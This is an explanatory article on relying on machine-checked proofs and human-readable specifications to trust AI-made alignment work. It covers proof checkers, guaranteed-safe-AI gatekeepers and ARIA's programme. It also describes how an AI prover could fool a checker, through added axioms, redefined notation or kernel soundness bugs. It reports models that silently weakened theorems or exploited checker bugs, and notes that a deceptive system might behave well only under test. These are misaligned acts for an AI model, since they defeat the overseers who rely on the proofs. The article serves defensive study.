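# Machine-checked proofs and human-readable specifications as a substitute for understanding AI-made alignment solutions

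## What is a machine-checked proof, and what would it spare people from understanding?

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written out so fully that a computer program can confirm every step. Mathematicians and computer scientists have produced such proofs since the 1970s, first for textbook mathematics and later for compilers, operating systems and other software. Some AI researchers now want to use them to decide when people may rely on AI work they cannot follow.

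The need arises in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. An AI might deliver a method for keeping a more capable successor under control. The method may run to a million lines or rest on mathematics that no person has worked with, so the people deciding whether to use it cannot judge it by reading it. They also cannot rely on the AI's assurance, since whether such systems can be trusted is the problem the method was supposed to solve. Under the proposal, people would read a short, exact statement of what the method guarantees. The AI would supply a proof that the method meets the statement, and a small program would check it, so people would not need to read the method or the proof.

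### Specifications, proofs and proof assistants

A formal specification is an exact statement, in a logic with fixed rules, of what a system must do or must never do. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers stored as lists of binary digits. The specification's precondition is that both input lists contain only zeros and ones. Its postcondition is that the output list also contains only zeros and ones and that its value equals the sum of the two input values. A separate definition of "value", a few lines long, turns a list of digits into a number. The specification has no rule about carrying digits from one column to the next, so the programmer may add the numbers in any way that gives the right sum.

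People write such statements and their proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. Lawrence Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes two things called proofs. The user types a script of high-level commands that tell the software what to try or search for. From this script, the software builds a proof object, a long chain of elementary steps that each apply one rule of the logic. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, decides whether to accept a proof. The search procedures around it can be elaborate and buggy without compromising this check, because the kernel rejects any faulty steps they produce.

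Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains the difference by treating a proof as a string of symbols. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so a blind search for a valid one soon becomes hopeless. With two choices per symbol, a proof of length 100 has about 10^30 candidates. If someone guesses the right halfway point, the search splits into two half-proofs of length 50, with roughly 2 × 10^15 candidates in all. A checker just reads the string once and compares each step with a short list of rules. For example, if a line consists of the statement B, the checker looks for an earlier line A and an earlier line "if A then B". This check doesn't depend on what A and B mean. The paper cites a verifier for the proof language MetaMath that is 300 lines of Python and whose running time is proportional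 to the length of the proof.

Checking a proof is easy, but somebody must first spell out the steps. The more steps a proof leaves implicit, the more work the checker must do, and early users ran into this problem immediately.

### The de Bruijn criterion

Around 1967, the Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn began thinking about a formal checker for mathematics, which led to Automath, a language for writing proofs that a computer could verify. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, recount its main test. L.S. van Benthem Jutting translated a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, into Automath, and a program by I. Zandleven checked the translation. The program sometimes stalled when checking whether two expressions were equal by definition, because the search could grow almost without limit. De Bruijn's solution was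 for a person to shorten the step by inserting an extra lemma or definition. He wanted the machine to do only what he regarded as administrative work, with people still doing the inventing.

The checking program may itself contain errors. Henk Barendregt named de Bruijn's answer to this problem the de Bruijn criterion in *The Impact of the Lambda Calculus in Logic and Computer Science* (1997). *On Kernel Size*, a web note on proof checkers, reproduces a wording of the criterion that requires public proof objects in a formalism that "a reasonably simple proof-checker can verify". The wording also includes the requirement that "One should be able to verify the program for this proof-checker 'by hand'." Barendregt's *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (2007) explains that complex products need tools to verify them, those tools need verifying in turn, and the regress ends only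 if the last tool is simple enough for a person to inspect.

The size of a theorem prover matters in practice. The computer scientist J Moore once said of NQTHM, a 1980s theorem prover, that for a long time anyone who wanted to believe its results would have done better to read all the proofs than to read the program, because the program was longer.

Some proof assistants, including Isabelle, don't follow de Bruijn. They use the LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised in the 1970s and which keeps only the theorems and discards the steps of their proofs. The programming language guarantees that only the kernel's rules can produce a theorem. Discarding the steps saves memory, but as Paulson notes, it leaves a sceptic no certificate to check with their own program. Being able to recheck a proof with another program is a considerable advantage when people distrust its author, especially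 since kernels, like other programs, have bugs.

### Pollack's two questions

If the checker is sound, what does a reader learn when it accepts a proof? Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagined someone handing over computer files and calling them a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n greater than 2. He divided the reader's problem into two questions.

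A formal proof of Fermat's last theorem raises two questions. The first is whether the files contain a correct derivation in the given logic, which a machine can check. The second is whether the formal statement they prove means what people mean by Fermat's last theorem. No machine can settle this, because the informal meaning exists only in people's understanding.

Pollack also specified what the reader must read: the formal statement, every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, and any assumptions the proof leaves open. The reader can skip the lemmas, the auxiliary definitions and the proof itself, because the machine has checked them. The proof is too long to search by eye for assumptions, so the reader must also trust the tool that prints the list of them.

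Pollack was replying to Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who had argued in 1979 that people come to believe mathematics through a community of readers, but believe a machine-checked proof "blindly as a pure act of faith, or not at all". Pollack agreed about the community but denied that belief in a machine-checked proof has to be blind. Readers can study a simple checker until they understand it, write their own, and check each other's proofs, so that understanding the checker replaces understanding the argument. He conceded that the substitution is incomplete, because the checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a physical machine, and trust in the machine depends on physics, which no one can confirm by reasoning alone.

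The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes the same distinction, between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user, and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. The user writes the statement in a trusted file, and the tool tests the submitted proof against it. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, a successful run guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement, uses only axioms the user permitted, and passes the kernel. All three guarantees concern Pollack's question about derivation, so the user still has to check that the statement in the trusted file is the right one.

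The problem of matching a formal statement to its intended meaning is small for Fermat's last theorem, because the formal statement looks much like the informal one and mathematicians agree on what whole numbers are. Paulson thinks the problem is much more serious when people formalise something in the real world, where the match between a definition and the thing it describes is inherently imprecise.

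### A sorting program

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be useless. Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, and specifies that for every input, no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. An AI returns a program that ignores its input and always outputs the empty list. This program meets the specification, because an empty list has no numbers that could be out of order, and any sound checker will accept the one-line proof.

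The customer forgot to demand that the output contain the numbers that went in. The first repairs that come to mind fail too. If the output must have the same length as the input, a program can answer [3, 1, 2] with [0, 0, 0]. If every number in the input must appear in the output and the reverse, a program can answer [3, 1, 3] with [1, 3] and lose the duplicate. What works is to count:

1. For all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].
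2. For every number v, v occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input.

The first condition fixes the order of the numbers, and the second fixes which numbers appear and how many times, so only one list satisfies both for each input. Every program that meets the specification therefore returns the same output, whether it is a ten-line textbook algorithm or ten thousand lines that no one can decipher. The customer doesn't need to read the code or the proof, but does need to read the two conditions closely, along with the definitions they use. If somebody had defined "occurs" by a counting function that returns zero for every number, the second condition would look the same but any list would satisfy it, which is why Pollack's reading list includes the definitions.

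Even the full specification leaves things out. A program can meet both conditions by trying every arrangement of the list until it finds one in order, but for 20 different numbers it may have to try about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements. A program that sends a copy of the list to a stranger can also meet both conditions. A customer who cares about speed or secrecy has to think of the conditions that would ensure them and add those to the specification.

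Weak specifications of this kind turn up in practice. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write a program for each usable one, with a proof that the program meets the specification. They blocked the obvious ways of cheating, such as changing the goal to something always true. They then read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications behind these successes were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. The sample was small, so these percentages are rough. In the programming language Dafny, the models gave trivial solutions when a specification was weak. This was not cheating, because the programs met the specifications as written. Some of the weaknesses came from AI translation between languages, and others came from people whose specifications left out parts of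 their own plain-language descriptions.

### The proposal and its premises

Tegmark and Omohundro make the most ambitious case for relying on such proofs. They divide making trustworthy software into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. AI would do nearly all of this work, but people would stay in charge of the specification. Their rule is that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." Each program would come with its proof, and secure hardware would run only programs whose proofs passed the check. The AI's motives would then no longer matter, because even a hostile system cannot prove a falsehood.

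They also argue that nothing short of proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from them. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find. This argument has two weaknesses. A true property has a proof, but the proof may be too long to write down. One that went through a computer's states one by one would double in length with each extra bit of memory. The argument also covers only violations that the formal description of the system can represent, not attacks through something the description omits.

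In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark turned the plan into a routine he calls "vericoding", as opposed to "vibe coding", where people ask for a program in plain English and hope it works. The human writes the specification, the AI returns code and a proof, and the human runs a small program to check the proof. Tegmark answered doubts about trusting code too long to read by saying that finding a needle in a haystack is hard, but confirming that you have found one is easy. The comparison fairly describes the gap between finding a proof and checking it, but it assumes that people know what they are looking for, and the customer with the sorting program did not.

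The plan depends on five separate conditions, and no checker can test them all. A checker will correctly accept a valid proof even if the property is wrong, the description of the world is inaccurate, or the reader misunderstands the specification.

1. **The checker is reliable.** It must accept only genuine proofs, even from an author looking for its flaws. This extends to the whole trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, from the kernel and axioms to the hardware.

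2. **An AI can find the proof.** Bursuc and colleagues report that at least one of their models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. The best single model managed about 68%, 31% and 18%. Most of those tasks needed fewer than 100 lines, and the figures date from 2025. By April 2026 *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a first-hand account by a developer of a verified compiler, described an AI that wrote a 7,800-line correctness proof in about four days, where a comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The same account warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem silently to make it easier to prove.

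3. **Someone can state the property.** Tegmark and Omohundro want guarantees that an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons, and they put off the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct" in favour of easier targets such as computer security. It is quite easy, they write, to specify that no one gets into a computer without valid credentials. Paulson names computer security as his pet grievance, a field where researchers have often formalised models and protocols dubiously so as to favour the result they wanted.

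4. **The world model is adequate.** A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, and the proposals known as guaranteed safe AI combine one with a specification and a verifier. A sorting program hardly needs one, since its whole task is to turn one list into another. A claim that an AI will not cause a pandemic needs biology, laboratories and people in the description. Pollack held that no one can ever model the world completely, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list, among the problems still to solve, how to bound the error when a computation stands in for a physical system.

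5. **People can read the specification.** They must be able to tell what it requires and notice what it omits. The sorting specification takes two lines and concerns something every reader already understands, and it still took several attempts to get right. A specification of safe conduct for a powerful AI would be much longer and would use concepts on which people disagree. Tegmark and Omohundro would have advanced AI help people to make sure that the specification is complete, which brings the system that people cannot yet trust into the one task reserved for them.

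## What would be proved: a trained model, its actions, or a theory of alignment?

The proof in the sorting example was about a program. People who talk of proving that an AI is safe may mean a proof about the trained network itself, ordinary software that the AI has written, a single action it proposes to take, or a whole class of AI systems. Each needs its own specification, so people would have to read something different in each case.

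### The trained network

A trained neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. It is a mathematical object, so people can state theorems about it. A typical theorem is that if no pixel of a particular photograph changes by more than one per cent, the network still labels it a stop sign. People can rely on this theorem without reading the weights, but they must read the definition of the permitted changes and the claim about the label, and make sure that the weights in the proof are the same as those in the car that uses the network.

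The statement covers only the relation between inputs and outputs. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a British research programme, notes that such a specification can express resistance to tampered inputs but not any kind of physical safety. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on facts outside the network, so a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. Even much simpler properties of neural networks are hard to verify with formal methods.

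One way around these difficulties is to keep the network out of the finished product. An AI can write an ordinary program to do the job, and people can ask for a proof about that program.

### Software that an AI writes

A proof about a program guarantees that the program's behaviour "is confined to its specification", according to a call for cybersecurity projects from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026).

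Even here, the proof needs some description of the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that translates a program from one language to another. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaw. The world model is small, but it must state which inputs can occur and what an attacker can do.

Google DeepMind has tried this on Signal, the encrypted messaging app. In plain English, a security goal of this kind might be that an attacker who breaks into a phone today still cannot read last week's messages. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol, and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program matches it, instruction by instruction. That was too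 much for anyone to read, and people didn't try. Human experts instead reviewed each formal statement of the security goals, according to a report in Punjabi by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). The researchers also put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved that each faulty version was insecure.

However, people have to read more than the security goals. They also have to check the formal definitions of the processor's instructions and of how Linux runs a program, which the agents also wrote. If one of those definitions is wrong, the proof is about a machine that behaves differently from the real one. The work also covered only portions of the protocol, as The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports.

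### Proof-carrying code

People can verify a program once and then use it for years, but an AI that runs a power grid constantly makes new decisions that no one can list in advance. An alternative is to require a proof with each decision, an approach computer scientists developed in the 1990s for programs from untrusted suppliers.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating system can check that a program is safe before running it. The operating system publishes a safety policy, which might list the parts of memory that a program may read or change and limit its processor time. The supplier then sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof against the program and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

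They called the result proof-carrying code. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* emphasised that the check needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority. The recipient therefore doesn't have to know or trust the supplier. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the recipient rejects the program, or the proof still fits and the altered program still obeys the policy.

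*Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* deals with two things the recipient has to get right. The policy must be consistent, because a supplier could prove anything from contradictory rules, and the host computer must behave as the policy assumes.

### The guaranteed safe AI architecture

To check a policy about memory, the recipient needs only a description of the computer, but if the untrusted party is an AI whose decisions affect people, the recipient also needs a description of the world. The guaranteed safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues therefore has three parts.

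The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the possible results with their probabilities. When a single set of probabilities would imply too much certainty, for example about how people will behave, it can return several. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy, meaning the AI's rule for choosing actions. The number might be the probability that someone comes to harm within a year. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the system passes if the result falls within a range people have agreed to allow.

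The formal definition is about a whole policy, which would bring back all the difficulties of proving things about networks. But the framework also allows a guarantee that covers only the AI's output, with a verifier that every output must pass. The AI itself can then remain opaque.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would give if someone managed to build them:

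| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Opaque simulator learned from data | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain-language rules that an opaque AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
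| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited, easily formalised properties | Test templates with random contents |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical formulas in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
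| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | The same sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a formula for how much remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
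| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to understand |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. According to the paper, level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since people then need to understand only the checker. The paper sets a higher standard for the world model, which people should ideally be able to understand because they have to trust that it is correct. A system can also mix levels of world model, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

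The paper's example of screening DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them can illustrate the order of events:

1. People agree on a world model that relates the structure of molecules to disease, and on a specification that caps the risk of harm. They settle both before the AI proposes anything.
2. The AI proposes a sequence. The proposal goes to the verifier, and the synthesis machine can't act on it yet.
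3. The AI, or another AI that specialises in proofs, supplies a certificate that the risk from this sequence stays below the cap.
4. The verifier checks the certificate against the sequence, the world model and the specification.
5. If the certificate passes, the machine makes the sequence. If it fails or never arrives, the machine does nothing, and the AI may revise its proposal.
6. A monitor then compares events with the world model's predictions. If they diverge, a backup system takes over, because simply switching off can be dangerous too, for example in a moving car.

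The statement to be proved in step 3 might be that, according to this model of how molecules cause disease, the chance that this sequence harms anyone is below one in a million. People must read the model, the definition of harm and the limit on risk, but they can skip the thousands of certificates that follow.

A refused sequence may be harmless but hard to prove harmless, and every such refusal gives the laboratory a reason to loosen the specification. Approving sequences one at a time can also miss a danger, because two harmless fragments may become dangerous when someone joins them. The world model therefore has to include what earlier approvals have already released.

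Small errors in the world model add up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps justifies only (1 − ε)^n confidence that the system will be safe in the real world. With ε = 0.001, that is 99% for ten steps but about 37% for a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Renewal helps only if people also correct the model in between. Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough.

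### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA set out to build this architecture. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned a "gatekeeper" made from the most capable AI models available. One component would help experts write world models and specifications, another would search for proofs, and a third would train AI controllers that are easy to verify. The programme would then demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or planning clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped that rival AI developers would have reason to agree to the approach if they believed it could make superhuman AI safe within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way.

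In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work and moved its £18 million to the toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, so a dedicated team would add little. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the applicants.

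Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. The second version of the plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives another reason for the change: international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on the toolkit and on cybersecurity. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, puts the total budget at £59 million and lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the first round finish. The programme ends in late 2027.

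ARIA has moved its money from proofs about what an AI does to proofs about software that an AI writes. It attributes the move to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so the change isn't evidence that gatekeepers can't work. But the large demonstration that might have shown that gatekeepers can work is no longer on its original schedule. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit of using AI in this work depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, even though the method is meant to avoid blind trust in it. As AI takes over the proofs, she expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, and the programme includes developing tools to help people audit them.

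### A theorem of alignment theory

A proof about a single action covers only that action, but a general theorem of the form "any agent trained or designed in this way has property P" could cover systems that no one has built yet. An AI might offer such a theorem as its solution to the alignment problem.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, one of the approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, shows what such a theorem could look like. It describes a person and an AI as two players in a game who are both trying to maximise the same reward, a numerical score for how well things turn out. Only the person knows what earns the reward, so the AI has to learn this from the person. If doing nothing is always one of the AI's options, a simple theorem is that the best joint strategy earns the person, on average, at least as much as any strategy in which the AI does nothing. The proof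 takes one line, because the best strategy in a set can't be worse than any other in the set.

A proof checker would rightly accept this. What it confirms is that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and a real AI may violate every one of them:

- The AI is trying to maximise the person's reward. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an AI may fail to adopt a goal even when people specify it correctly. Most sources of data also fit several different reward functions, however much data there is.
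- The AI finds the best strategy. A trained network only approximates one, and nobody may know how closely.
- The person plays their part in that strategy. Real people make mistakes, and many methods of learning rewards are highly sensitive to what they assume about human behaviour.

Anyone who wants to rely on the theorem must read all its assumptions and its definitions of agent, reward and best strategy, then judge whether the actual machine fits them. The proof assistant can't check that fit, because it works only with the definitions.

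Some theorems describe agents that no one can build, such as an AI that weighs every possible theory of the world exactly as probability theory prescribes. This usually takes far too much computation, so real systems approximate it. A proof that the approximation improves with more computing power would not show how good it is at deployment, unless the proof also bounds the error at that point.

People could try to close the gap by proving that a particular network meets the assumptions, but that is again a proof about a trained network. They could also test the network, but tests are informative only if the network is used in conditions similar to those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system might detect a test and behave well only while it lasts.

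## Can a proof checker be trusted when an AI writes the proof?

Every use of proof described so far depends on a checker that accepts only valid proofs. For decades, the people who wrote machine-checked proofs wanted them to be right, so a flaw in the checker did little harm unless someone ran into it by accident. An AI that earns a reward for every accepted proof may run into flaws far more often, and an AI that wants to mislead people may search for them. In 2026, researchers using AI found a series of such flaws, which provide evidence about how far checkers can be trusted.

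The usual evidence of a flaw in a proof checker is a proof of False, a built-in statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from False, so someone who can prove it can also prove that a dangerous AI is safe. A defect that lets a checker accept a proof of False is called a soundness bug.

### The trusted base, layer by layer

Most of the recent evidence concerns Lean, whose trusted base has five layers:

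1. The logic and its axioms. An axiom is a statement that the logic accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three. They say that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that a proof may pick an element from any non-empty collection without saying which, and that related objects can be merged into one. If the rules and axioms contradicted each other, even a perfect checker would accept a proof of False.

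2. The kernel. The 300-line verifier for MetaMath shows how small a checker can be when the proof language has very few rules. Lean's kernel has more to do. It decides whether two expressions compute to the same value, and it generates the rules for reasoning about every new data type that a user defines. Both jobs led to soundness bugs in 2026.

3. The software that turns source text into kernel input. People write Lean in a compact notation. A much larger program, the elaborator, expands the notation, fills in what the author left out and runs the proof-search commands. The kernel catches the elaborator's mistakes in a proof, but if the elaborator misreads the theorem's statement, the kernel checks the wrong theorem.

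4. The compiler and the runtime. The official kernel is a C++ program. It relies on a compiler, on Lean's software for managing memory, and on GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. In September 2026 Lean (2026) began to require a recent version of GMP, because bugs in older versions could produce unsound results in rare cases. Anyone who wants a verified program, and not only a theorem, must also trust the compiler that turns the program into machine code.

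5. The operating system and the hardware. A random fault matters little, because a second run on another machine would expose it. A hostile proof file is more worrying, since merely opening a Lean file can run whatever code its author put there. Jason Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, a thread on the chat forum of Lean's users and developers, was reminded of the ILOVEYOU computer virus of 2000. Another participant, Niels Voss, suggested rechecking such proofs on a separate machine that never runs the author's code.

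### Stored proofs and the LCF design

Whether a sceptic can recheck a proof on another machine depends on what the proof assistant keeps. Rocq and Lean keep a complete proof object, which anyone can recheck with their own program. The original LCF design keeps only the theorems.

Milner adopted that design because his computer had too little memory. His first proof assistant, at Stanford in 1972, ran on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte, and the proofs filled it, as Paulson recounts in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. In the next version, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type that only the kernel's rules could create.

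This protects well against honest mistakes but less well against a hostile author, whose code runs in the same program as the kernel and might exploit a flaw in the language to forge a theorem.

Paulson also wants proof scripts that people can read, as a further safeguard. A readable proof can expose a wrong definition, because the steps stop following the expected line of reasoning. But no one can check millions of lines this way. He also imagined a contractor who delivers a "verified" operating system and hides its shortcuts, perhaps by tampering with how the proof assistant reads and displays formulas. In 2022 he thought that designing proof assistants to guard against such a contractor seemed paranoid. But people who receive proofs from an AI they can't yet trust have to plan for this kind of deception.

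### Failures that need no kernel bug

The kernel checks only what it is given, so a dishonest or careless author can get around it without breaking it. One way is to add an axiom, which any Lean file may do. An AI that fails to prove a difficult lemma could declare it as an axiom and build on it. The kernel would correctly accept the result, because the theorem does follow from the axioms. Banning new axioms altogether would go too far, since some benchmarks use them legitimately to set a problem. Instead, the reader has to check which axioms the theorem depends on.

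*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a short file that Lean marked as a checked proof of the theorem. The file exploited a defect in a text-extraction function, which gave one answer by its logical definition and another when compiled. Lean has an optional shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the answer, and the file used it to turn the disagreement into a contradiction. The trick was visible in the list of axioms, which had a fourth entry recording the shortcut. Trail of Bits found the defect while using GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to test a code review method. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

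An author can also change the notation, because a Lean file can redefine the plus sign. Rute posted a two-line file that made plus mean multiplication and so "proved" that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the statement it checked was 1 × 0 = 0. The file passed the ordinary build, the axiom list and lean4checker, which runs a file's proofs through the kernel again. The commands that display a theorem still printed 1 + 0 = 0.

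In the third kind of failure, the theorem never reaches the kernel. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to write Lean proofs by rewarding it for accepted ones. In 2025 Lean users found that one of the model's published solutions proved nothing. It was supposed to show that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. One step used `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a useful lemma, and was left unproved. Lean should have reported an error, but it silently dropped the theorem, and the kernel found no errors in what remained.

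Rute points out that Lean4checker would have missed this too, because it didn't check that the theorem existed. He was also struck that the failure took only an ordinary command, since people had assumed that getting a theorem past the kernel would require special code. A model that tries millions of things will sometimes hit a bug, and training then rewards it for using the bug again, so he doesn't suppose that the model had a devious plan.

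The remedy for all three failures is to compare the submission with a trusted copy of the theorem:

1. Someone other than the prover writes a reference file that contains the statement and leaves the proof blank.
2. A tool runs the submitted proofs through the kernel again.
3. It looks for the required theorem in the result, and rejects the submission if the theorem is missing.
4. It compares the two statements in the form that the kernel sees, where an altered plus sign no longer looks like addition.
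5. It lists the axioms and rejects any that the user hasn't allowed.

SafeVerify, a tool by the pseudonymous Lean user GasStationManager, worked roughly this way in 2025, and Rute asked Lean's developers for an official equivalent. By July 2026 the developers were recommending Comparator for possibly dishonest proofs. The comparison with a reference file is less complete when the AI also supplies the program that the theorem is about, because the file can't contain that program in advance. SafeVerify therefore also bans certain keywords in submissions, one of which would let a program that runs forever pass as meeting its specification.

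### The soundness bugs of 2026

A dishonest prover that can't change the statement or add axioms has to exploit a bug in the kernel, the program that checks the proof. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, used tips from experts to find seven proofs of False, which a sound checker would reject, in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but researchers using AI found several there between July and September.

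On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. For one kind of declaration, the kernel skipped a check that it applied to definitions and theorems. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, an attacker could use the bug only by running a program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect Comparator.

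On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on a bug. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. Lean accepted the disproof, as did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

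According to the developers' account, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, two unrelated defects were responsible. When users defined a data type in terms of itself inside another type, Lean's kernel left some parts of the definition unchecked. Nanoda checked those parts but failed to check a name elsewhere in the proof. The file was built so that the old nanoda accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never checked.

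On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix one hour later. The nanoda bug had been reported and fixed about a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. The Lean release notes of 28 July warned that the bug could be exploited even against people who used Comparator, and urged anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

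The developers then reviewed the kernel, and on 10 August Lean published a list of twelve changes. The list describes five of the underlying problems, including the two from July, as soundness bugs or issues, and a sixth as a possible one. Two of the five affected users of Comparator.

Three more ways to prove False followed in the release of 14 September, all found by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with the company's internal models. In the first, the kernel stored earlier answers in a way that could make a later answer depend on the order of the questions. In the second, it treated "cannot tell" as "no" and so skipped a safeguard. The third was in a counter that Lean's runtime uses to track memory, outside the kernel's logic. All three needed deliberately constructed input, so Lean's developers advise that they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people who check only their own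 work.

Lean isn't unusual in having such bugs. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson declined to gloat over the Collatz affair, noting that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Finding such a bug and constructing a proof that exploits it used to require intimate knowledge of the kernel, but strong models now let many more people do this, including people who defend the kernel.

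### Independent and verified checkers

Because Lean stores its proofs, anyone can write another program to check them. Lean (2026), a presentation from June, lists checkers in C++, Rust and Lean itself and invites people to submit their own to a public testing site, the Lean Kernel Arena. By late November the Lean site included one in assembly language, a notation for the processor's own instructions. The usual reason for having several checkers, given in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

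The summer's bugs put this to the test. Nanoda and Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean by Mario Carneiro, fared as follows:

| Bug in official Lean | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Collatz "disproof", July | Accepted by a week-old version, through a separate bug | Affected |
| Answers that depended on order, September | Rejected the false proofs | Not reported |
| "Cannot tell" treated as "no", September | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
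| Memory counter, September | Unaffected | Runs on the same runtime |

Lean4Lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because its code for handling data types was translated from the kernel's. Programmers working separately from the same description of a logic can also make the same mistake, which may be why nanoda accepted the false proof in September. Even so, a user running current versions of both checkers would probably have caught all four.

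Adding checkers helps less against a prover that searches for flaws than against accidental errors. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one bad proof in a million. But a prover that knows of a flaw in each checker can try to exploit both flaws in one file, as happened in the Collatz case. The prover then has to find one more flaw for each checker added, though a checker that copies another's code may add no extra work.

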